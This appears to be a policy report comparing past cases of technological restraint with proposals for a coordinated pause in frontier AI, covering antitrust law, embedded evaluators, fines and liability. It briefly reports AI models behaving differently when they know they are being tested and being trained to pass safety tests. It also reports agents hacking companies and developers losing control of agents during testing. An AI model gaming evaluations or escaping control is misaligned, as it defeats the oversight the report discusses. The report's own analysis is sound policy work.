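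DuPont wanted weak regulation of CFCs. *Du Pont*, a critical case study by a campaign group, quotes the company telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". The company preferred the Montreal Protocol, the treaty governments agreed that September, because it bound European competitors and was weaker than the US rules DuPont feared. The treaty required CFC production to fall by half by about 2000.

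In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs entirely. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that the company was already selling substitutes for foam packaging and for cleaning electronics. DuPont said it had based the decision on science alone. The timing supports that, but Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont had decided in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes, and that the new evidence only made it act sooner. DuPont probably would not have acted as quickly on the same evidence if it had had no substitutes to sell.

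The Montreal Protocol has ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-destroying chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). Its members restrict trade with countries that stay outside, and rich members help poorer ones pay to phase out the chemicals. Cheating is hard to hide because the gases collect in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again.

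Congress taxed DuPont's windfall from the last CFC sales and later restricted some of the substitutes. But small producers, especially in developing countries, lost much more because they couldn't compete in the new markets.

### Geneticists stop before an accident

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and grow the result in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to take DNA from a monkey virus that could cause tumours in rodents and insert it into a type of bacterium that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after colleagues objected. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses.

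About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most recombinant DNA research under safety rules, with stricter rules for riskier experiments. They required some experiments to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued formal guidelines based on these rules in 1976.

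No laboratory is known to have broken the moratorium. Few groups had the skills to do the work, most of them knew each other, and a scientist who cheated could hardly publish the result. The moratorium delayed researchers by only about seven months, in a few kinds of experiment, and almost no company yet had money at stake. Genentech, the first large firm to use the technique, was founded in 1976.

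In 1977, soon after the new rules were introduced, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. The team was racing a group at Harvard to copy the insulin gene, which had obvious commercial value. The San Francisco team said it destroyed the material and started again with an approved carrier.

The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments is the clearest historical case of experts stopping before anything had gone wrong. It worked partly because they could say what would let them restart. The dangers they feared never appeared, and the NIH began to relax its rules within a few years. Nobody knew in 1974 that this would happen, and finding out safely required little sacrifice, though sceptics can read the outcome as proof that the pause was unnecessary.

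### A treaty without inspectors

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, but the United States lost little by giving the weapons up. Nixon's advisers doubted that they were much use in war, since they acted slowly, depended on the weather and could infect the army that used them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and it had an interest in keeping a cheap means of mass killing away from poorer countries.

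The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans countries from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. The treaty did not provide for inspectors. The Soviet Union was one of its three official custodians, with the United States and Britain, but it began a large expansion of its secret weapons programme at about the time it signed. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that pretended to do civilian research. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons.

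Soviet scientists argued that the new genetics would make biological weapons more effective, so the discovery that Berg and his colleagues had handled so carefully helped revive an arms race elsewhere. States that doubt a weapon's military value can change their minds when the technology improves.

In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but couldn't prove anything until a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. The Soviet Union had violated the Biological Weapons Convention for its entire time as a member without being penalised.

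Some people in the Soviet biological weapons programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Without inspections, the United States had no convincing way to show that it had ended its own programme. Governments spent years negotiating a system of checks, but the Bush administration rejected the draft in 2001. It argued that inspectors would miss determined cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories.

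Most countries have kept to the Biological Weapons Convention, as far as anyone can tell. But many of them didn't want biological weapons anyway, and the treaty failed to stop the Soviet Union, the government that wanted them most.

### What nuclear inspectors could count

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 today. The end of the Cold War explains much of the fall, but treaties also helped Washington and Moscow each trust that the other was cutting too. Both saved money by giving up weapons they could spare, and each kept enough to destroy the other.

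The first agreements, in 1972, relied on satellites, which could count missile silos and submarines without anyone's permission. In 1983 American satellites found a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences forbade it. Although the satellites detected the radar quickly, the Soviet government denied breaking the treaty for six years. It admitted the violation and agreed to tear the radar down in 1989, only after the political mood had changed.

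The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of ground-launched missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991 while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what came out. A total ban is easier to check than a limit, because a single banned missile proves a violation. But the inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019.

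Under New START, which took effect in 2011, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 inspection visits a year. Inspectors could choose a missile and check how many warheads it carried. They made more than 300 visits before the pandemic stopped them in 2020. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The inspections never covered warheads in storage or those for short-range weapons. Warheads are small and easy to hide, and both countries wanted to keep their designs secret.

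Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries without nuclear weapons don't divert material to build them. Before 1991 Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while the agency inspected the sites Iraq had declared. Governments then agreed on wider powers for inspectors, though each country can decide whether to accept them. In 1992 the agency found discrepancies in North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea still left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and no other government was willing or able to stop it.

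Efforts to limit nuclear weapons also had some successes. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them and let inspectors confirm that they were gone. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Inspections helped, but so did American security guarantees, which gave allies such as Germany and Japan a reason not to build their own weapons.

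Judging by the record, inspection seems to work well for large objects that a government has agreed to show. When two governments both want to keep an agreement, inspection can reassure each that the other is complying. It can also give warning when one no longer wants to keep the agreement, but it cannot make other governments willing to respond.

### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

Six conditions recur in these cases, although no case met them all. A dash in the table means that the condition doesn't apply.

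| Condition | Chemical industry | Nuclear plants | CFCs | Genetics | Biological weapons | Nuclear arms | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible disaster | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Partly: agents hacked several companies, but killed nobody |
| Cheap substitute | Partly | — | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly no: older models can do some of the work, but customers and armies want the best |
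| Few actors | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for now: a handful of companies in two countries lead, with others months behind |
| Observable violations | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly: outsiders can see releases, but not most training or internal deployment |
| Penalties | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Weak | Weak: the White House Accord has none, and state laws mainly require disclosure |
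| Doubt about military value | — | — | — | — | In Washington only | Only about surplus weapons | No: both Washington and Beijing expect AI to make them stronger |
| **Did restraint hold?** | Not on pollution | Mostly | Yes | Yes, for months | Not in Moscow | For decades, then lapsed | Short halts so far |

Frontier AI fully meets only one of the six conditions, and that one may not last. Its prospects for restraint are worse than those of CFCs were in 1987. It resembles biological weapons in some ways, such as being easy to hide, but few governments in 1975 thought biological weapons would decide the next war, and many now think AI might.

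Disasters seem to matter less than people often assume. Bhopal killed thousands, yet Responsible Care didn't reduce its members' pollution, while the geneticists stopped without any accident. Disasters helped start several of these efforts, but the efforts lasted because the participants were few, could see cheating and had some way to respond to it. Six hand-picked cases can't prove this, but it fits the models in which companies limit their pace only if they notice in time that a rival is pulling ahead.

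Some of the conditions can also change. CFCs had no acceptable substitute in 1980, partly because DuPont had no reason to finish developing one, and the prospect of a law changed that within a few years. Falkner (2005) argues that companies helped to shape the ozone treaty because they controlled which technologies were available. AI developers have similar influence. A cheap way to make powerful models reliably safe would help with AI roughly as the new refrigerants helped to protect the ozone layer. Laws could supply the missing penalties, and inspections could make violations easier to see.

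### Why history can mislead

Successful restraint is easy to forget because the abandoned technology never appeared. Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built, is much better remembered than the larger one Boeing was designing when Congress cut off its funding in 1971, after protests about noise, pollution and cost. A list of famous technologies leaves out most of those that people gave up, so it makes restraint look rarer than it is. But counting every abandoned project would make restraint look too common. Boeing's airliner might have lost money, and dropping a project because it is a bad investment shouldn't count as restraint.

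The other warning is that most of these technologies were worth far less than AI, which is a reason for pessimism. CFCs brought in about $1 billion a year, which even after inflation is less than Anthropic now earns in a month. The geneticists paused before their field had an industry, and Nixon gave up weapons his own advisers thought were of little use. Nuclear power and the chemical industry as a whole were worth much more, but those companies only agreed to run their plants more carefully. No industry in the six cases abandoned its most valuable product while customers still wanted it and nothing could replace it.

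## Can competing AI companies agree to slow down together?

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow or temporarily pause its frontier development if other leading developers, in several countries, verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as saying that a credible pause also needs rules on when it starts, when it ends and who settles disputes, but Anthropic left those rules for others to work out.

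This offer doesn't show that Anthropic would stop if its rivals did, because a company that expected nobody to accept would make the same offer. In November Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi takes him to mean a pause that leaves China out, which would be consistent with the June offer. But Amodei also gave reasons that apply to a worldwide pause, including AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. A rival could reasonably conclude that Anthropic would join an agreement to slow down, but perhaps not one to stop.

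### Pausing after a failed test

Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, had proposed many of the missing rules in 2023. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside testers check frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software flaws or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and stops work on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models too.
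4. The developer isolates the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only once a safety threshold is met, and this may be stricter than the test the model failed.

During a pause, developers would also stop publishing related research and restrict access to similar models that customers already use. Restricting access would immediately reduce their revenue. Developers cannot restrict access to open-weight models after release, so members would have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models.

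OpenAI took most of these steps on its own in August 2026 with Astra. Its rivals knew because OpenAI announced it, but no agreement required them to stop similar work.

Alaga and Schuett don't define how badly a model must do to fail or which models count as similar, and both are difficult to define. Similarity might depend on the models' design, size, training data or computing power. Under a broad definition of similarity, one failure could stop the whole industry, while a narrow one would let a rival carry on with almost the same model.

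The tests could also mislead, because developers might train a model to pass them without making it safer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and research by OpenAI have found that a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour, which can make the tests more misleading. A pause carries another risk, because if developers keep improving their methods on small models, capabilities could jump when large training runs resume.

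The scheme comes in four versions, which differ mainly in who has the power to stop and restart work.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who tells other developers | Who checks that they pause | Who decides when to restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody in particular; results are public | Whistleblowers and the public | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer whose model failed | The other developers | The developers together |
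| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest option to arrange, but companies can also abandon it most easily. A pausing agreement adds penalties, but a company can still break the contract and pay the penalty. In the earlier two-company example, where the prize is 100, a company facing a 30% risk of a setback gains about 26 by racing against a safe rival. The penalty would have to exceed 26 if the company were certain to be caught, and 52 if it had an even chance of being caught. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue for this reason.

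"Coordinated Pausing" suggests that an outside auditor shared by the companies offers the best balance between what would help society and what companies might accept, though it favours an eventual legal duty to pause. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought AI laboratories should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Letting laboratories scrutinise each other was among the least popular ideas in the same survey, which is a practical reason to use an outside auditor.

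### Why the law may forbid it

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against the harm to competition. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without considering their purpose, and agreements to limit output are usually among them. Companies that agree to stop developing and releasing products are, at least in form, limiting output.

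Felstead thinks the legal risk depends on how much the companies commit to. A company that decides on its own to pause faces little risk, because it has agreed to nothing. A formal agreement to pause carries the most risk. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market. Courts can also find a conspiracy where the contracts are separate. In 2015 an American appeals court held that Apple had organised a conspiracy among book publishers, although it had signed a separate contract with each.

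Safety may not work as a defence in an antitrust case. The National Society of Professional Engineers' ethics code banned competitive bidding, and the society argued that price competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". In the court's view, Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and an industry couldn't decide otherwise for itself.

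Felstead suggests that a judge might treat frontier AI differently because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired the engineer, so the difference is mainly one of scale.

The features that make a pause effective also make it easier to prosecute under antitrust law. A binding commitment is evidence of an agreement, and a duty to notify leaves a record of what the companies told each other. Checks show that they monitored one another's output, and penalties show that they enforced the limits. Cartels use the same tools because their members also gain by cheating. In the 1990s, for example, the companies that fixed the price of lysine, an animal feed additive, reported their sales to one another and agreed that any company that sold too much would compensate the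 rest. If AI companies removed all these features to satisfy their lawyers, the pause would be voluntary again.

The threat of a lawsuit may be enough to stop an agreement. Successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses, and customers can sue as a group. State attorneys general can sue even if the federal government approves the agreement. At least one state is willing to sue a frontier developer. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that its culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If OpenAI joined a pact to slow down, it could be sued for that as well.

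### Ways through the law

The quickest remedy would be guidance from the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission. The agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. By late June 2026 they had not replaced them, but they had opened a joint public inquiry into new ones, and several submissions had asked them to protect safety work between AI companies. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when courts should weigh the benefits of a pause instead of condemning it outright. Guidance would make a federal case less likely, but it wouldn't bind judges, states or private plaintiffs.

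Congress could exempt safety pauses from antitrust law, as it has done for some activities in other industries. It could also give them the weaker protection that joint research ventures have had since 1984. Courts must judge those ventures under the rule of reason, which weighs their benefits and harms to competition, and ventures that register with the government can limit the damages they face to a plaintiff's actual losses. A similar law for pauses would reduce the legal risk without making every agreement lawful.

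A shared auditor needs no new law, and AI companies have tried part of the arrangement. In a pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. Rivals can evidently trust the same outsider with sensitive material. But the pilot only assessed risks and did not commit the companies to pause if one of them failed, and a commitment to pause is what raises the legal problem.

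A standards body would be another intermediary. Alaga and Schuett suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, could require its members to pause when any member's model fails. According to the Indian Express, Amodei thinks companies should set standards together while they wait for laws, and that embedded evaluators would make this work better. A body that set standards for testing and security would carry less legal risk than one that could order its members to stop, but it would also slow them down less.

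Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Companies that fear antitrust liability for agreeing to a pause can also jointly ask Congress to require one. The Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors don't break the Sherman Act by lobbying together for legislation, even if it would restrict competition.

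European law is somewhat more flexible. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and Alaga and Schuett warn that even talks between developers about pausing could violate it. But it allows exceptions for agreements that bring enough benefit, if consumers get a fair share of that benefit and the restriction goes no further than necessary. In 1999 the European Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing the least efficient models. It counted environmental benefits as well as savings on electricity bills. That precedent is closer to a safety pause than the Professional Engineers case is. But companies must now judge for themselves whether they qualify, and American developers would still have to comply with American law.

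### Evaluators inside the companies

An agreement between rivals also needs someone to check it. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, and compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place alongside a bank's own staff. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* summarises Anthropic's reasoning that regulators put examiners inside large banks to catch dangerous behaviour in time, because a large bank knows its own risks better than any outside observer. Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiner, although American banks help pay for their supervision through fees.

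Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describe the main terms, as do two news reports, NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

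| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | METR; SecureBio and Accenture at an earlier stage | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | For six METR staff, roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Whatever OpenAI and the assessor agree each study needs, such as source code, training data and unfinished models |
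| Main limits | No customer data, privileged legal material or model architecture | No internal Slack messages, according to one critic; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute | Public reports; Apollo can explain the limits on its work |

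Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues the programme falls short of that pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots, and that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

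Settling what evaluators could publish also took some bargaining. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, both companies sought significant control over publication because they feared trade secrets would leak, and Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. METR lists reviews it has since published, on 20 October and 5 November, of parts of Anthropic's August risk report.

Press coverage does not make clear who pays the evaluators or on what terms a company could end their access. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR has relied on donations in the past and said it took no payment from developers for its evaluations, though it accepted free access and computing credits. Accenture also helps businesses adopt Claude, so it could lose other work if it quarrelled with Anthropic. Both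 programmes are voluntary, and Apollo's lasts only four months, so a company that disliked an evaluator could presumably let the arrangement lapse. The evaluator could tell the public, but rivals would have no way to check on the company when they most needed to.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs as saying that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory. His company sells security services. Still, his claim is plausible, because Anthropic has nearly 900 employees for each of METR's six evaluators. But checking a pause is a narrower job than checking everything a company does. Six people with access to training records should be able to tell whether a large training run has started.

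If one company's model failed, auditors would find it hard to judge whether a rival's model was similar enough to be stopped too, because METR can't routinely see the architecture of Anthropic's models. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it would need new permission from both before it could warn one that the other's model had failed, because its team at Anthropic can't share confidential information even with METR colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This restriction protects trade secrets and helps with antitrust law.

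### When one company stays outside

A pact can delay dangerous capabilities only until an outsider develops them. If the outsider keeps going at full speed, the delay can't exceed the members' original lead, however they slow down. Suppose the members are L months ahead and slow to a fraction r of full speed. The gap closes by 1 − r months of progress each month, so the outsider catches up after L/(1 − r) months. With a nine-month lead and members at half speed, that takes 18 months. The members make nine months' worth of progress in that time, so they have gained a delay of nine months. A complete pause would gain the same delay but end after nine months.

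An American company that refused to join a pact would damage it more than China's refusal would, because American developers' leads over each other are usually shorter than their lead over China. Amodei thinks an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. But by his estimate of the American lead, a pact without China would rarely gain more than a year unless export controls or better security slowed Chinese developers.

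Alaga and Schuett thought the worry about China was overblown, because pauses would be short, export controls limited China's access to chips, and Chinese companies feared that their government would punish them for building language models. The first argument still holds, but the other two have weakened since 2023 because the US has loosened its chip controls and Chinese developers have built models close to the frontier.

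Some outsiders might join only a weaker pact. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, after endorsing Amodei's essay, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would protect the public from misuse, but companies could still use the withheld models to build stronger ones.

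Companies that agree to slow down also have few ways to pressure one that stays out. Alaga and Schuett suggest that cloud providers could write pauses into their terms of service, but they warn developers not to retaliate against non-participants, because of antitrust law. Governments restricted trade with countries outside the ozone treaty, but AI companies that jointly cut off a rival could face a second antitrust claim.

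### When a safety pact becomes a cartel

A pact to slow down looks more like a cartel when it needs fewer companies. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier. If so, those two could slow frontier development on their own. They would also have less reason to cut prices, since neither would fear losing customers to the other's next model. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory monopolies" that would keep China out.

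Companies have used safety claims to block competitors before. In 1980, American makers of steel electrical conduit packed a fire safety association's meeting with people they had recruited to vote against plastic conduit, which they called a fire hazard. In 1988, the Supreme Court let a verdict against the largest of them stand. An AI developer could similarly exaggerate a danger to stop its rivals when it is ahead or to catch up when it is behind. Alaga and Schuett propose countering this with transparent tests and protection for whistleblowers.

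Cooperation can also hold safety back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. If AI companies agreed on common safety standards, they could likewise end up treating those standards as a limit, and no company would then gain by being more careful than the rest.

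Felstead opposes a general antitrust exemption for AI companies but wants a narrow one, with conditions that rule out ordinary collusion. Under a genuine safety pact, outsiders would run the tests, each pause would end when a model met the threshold, and new developers could join on equal terms. Members would still compete on price and on any safety measures beyond the minimum. Regulators could check most of this if companies had to notify them before a pact began, as American law already requires for large mergers.

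## What laws could make restraint cheaper than racing?

A law can make every developer within its reach wait at the same time, and companies that obey it are not forming a cartel. But the law achieves little if breaking it pays. A penalty deters a company that cares only about money when

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule.

"Caught" has to mean caught and punished, because a breach that a regulator notices and lets pass costs the company nothing.

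### How large would a fine have to be?

Suppose a company has an annual turnover of $65 billion, slightly less than Anthropic would take in over a year at its third-quarter rate, and would gain $3 billion by skipping a safeguard and releasing a model sooner. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover, or $1.95 billion for this company. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

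| | Maximum penalty | Expected penalty at an 80% chance of being caught | Expected penalty at a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.95 billion | $1.56 billion | $390 million |
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $800,000 | $200,000 |

Neither law deters this company. Even if it were certain to pay the EU's maximum fine, it would come out about $1 billion ahead. To deter it, a fine would have to exceed $3.75 billion (5.8% of turnover) at an 80% chance of being caught, and $15 billion (23%) at a 20% chance. To reach those amounts under SB 53, California would have to prove 3,750 separate violations in the first case and 15,000 in the second.

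The EU's maximum fine can also be much lower for a fast-growing company, because it depends on revenue in the previous financial year. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, so a fine in 2026 could not exceed about $138 million.

Daily fines can make restraint cheaper than racing only if they are large. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create a federal AI Safety Board and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). At that maximum, a single violation would have to last about 33 years to cost $3 billion.

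Courts can deter violations more strongly by also taking back the gain. If the company had to return the $3 billion and pay the EU's maximum fine, breaking the rule would lose money on average once the chance of being caught passed 61%.

Giving a regulator the power to block the model affects the company's calculation for the same reason. Suppose the model would bring in $500 million a week, and a regulator that catches the company blocks sales for the eight weeks it takes to add the safeguard. The company then loses $4 billion of sales and never gets the $3 billion. Even without a fine, skipping the safeguard pays only if the chance of being caught is below 43%. The real threshold is somewhat higher, because the company loses less in profit than in sales.

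Boeing's experience shows that halting the use of a product can cost a company far more than a fine. After two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people, American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The grounding cost Boeing roughly $20 billion, whereas its criminal penalty for deceiving the regulator was $243.6 million. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam says that an order to stop using an AI system in Europe could likewise hurt more than a fine.

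Companies often obey laws even when the fines are small, because breaking the law upsets customers, staff and directors. But a developer that believes it is racing for an enormous prize is among the companies most likely to treat a fine as a business expense.

### What does the law already require?

All developers of general-purpose AI models sold in the EU must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market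 (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

A company can show that it complies with the EU AI Act by signing a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the whole code, but Meta has refused to sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Meta must still obey the Act and prove its compliance another way.

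California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the law's main duties. Before releasing a new frontier model, a developer must publish a report on it. It must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Developers with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Only the state's attorney general can sue a company that doesn't comply.

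The law allows fines when a company breaks its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. This gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a specific promise is easier to break. thezvi concludes that a company can also give the state one framework and keep another "for real", noting that Anthropic produced a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own Responsible Scaling Policy.

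New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois passed its own transparency law, SB 315, in 2026.

The three state laws make it easier to learn what developers are doing, which raises the chance of catching a company that lies. They don't set a level of danger at which a company must stop.

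### What have regulators enforced?

The Commission used its new powers within a month. It sent information requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. These requests concern copyright more than catastrophic risk. It also sent a smaller set, about safety and security, to developers it has not named. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission can fine companies for misleading answers and can test a model itself if the answers are inadequate.

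No fine was publicly known by early December. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, describes the Commission's approach before August as very cooperative, and the four months since then are a short time for an investigation. A draft EU rule would give officials more time by letting them restart the five-year limit on fining a company at each of six investigative steps, up to a maximum of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*).

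US pressure may make fines less likely. When the European Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". If the Commission catches a breach but hesitates to punish it, companies will lower their estimate of the risk of being fined. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years.

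California has gone further by suing OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is suing for unfair competition and public nuisance. It also reports that OpenAI had told the state of more than 80 cases in which the company lost control of agents during testing. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from models while experimenting with them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

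The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as violations by two defendants, the total would be $400,000, about what OpenAI earned every five minutes in the third quarter. But courts can count violations differently. In a case about the misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California judge fined Johnson & Johnson $1,250 for each of some 275,000 violations. An appeals court later reduced the total from $344 million to $302 million.

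More importantly, California has also asked the court to take away any profits from the alleged misconduct and to order OpenAI to change how it operates. A court order could restrain OpenAI without a new law, but a judge would have to decide which safeguards are good enough.

Four advocacy groups want orders of this kind against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026). If the groups won, no defendant would fall behind the others by complying. But since 2004 California has let private plaintiffs sue under its Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property themselves, so the companies may be able to end the case early.

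### Making developers pay for the harm

Civil liability makes a company pay according to the damage it did, rather than the rule it broke, as a fine does. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm it causes has the same reason as everyone else to prevent it. Liability also doesn't require lawmakers to know in advance which safeguards work.

Liability gives a company too little reason to prevent harm that exceeds what it can pay. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, so a $3 billion safeguard that removes the risk is worth buying. But the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion and it won't buy the safeguard. A developer worth $2 trillion, about what Anthropic was worth when it was listed, could pay the full $1 trillion, so it would buy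 the safeguard.

Liability restrains a rich leader more than a poorer challenger, who has less to lose in damages, even though the challenger has less reason to be careful, judging by the racing models. Liability also adds little deterrence against a disaster so large that it would ruin the developer anyway.

Compulsory insurance could fill part of the gap. In this example, the safeguard pays for itself only if the developer has $300 billion at stake, so the law could require $200 billion of cover. An insurer would charge at least $2 billion for it, and could drop the charge if the developer adopted the safeguard. The $2 billion saved, plus the $1 billion the developer already expected to lose, would match the safeguard's cost.

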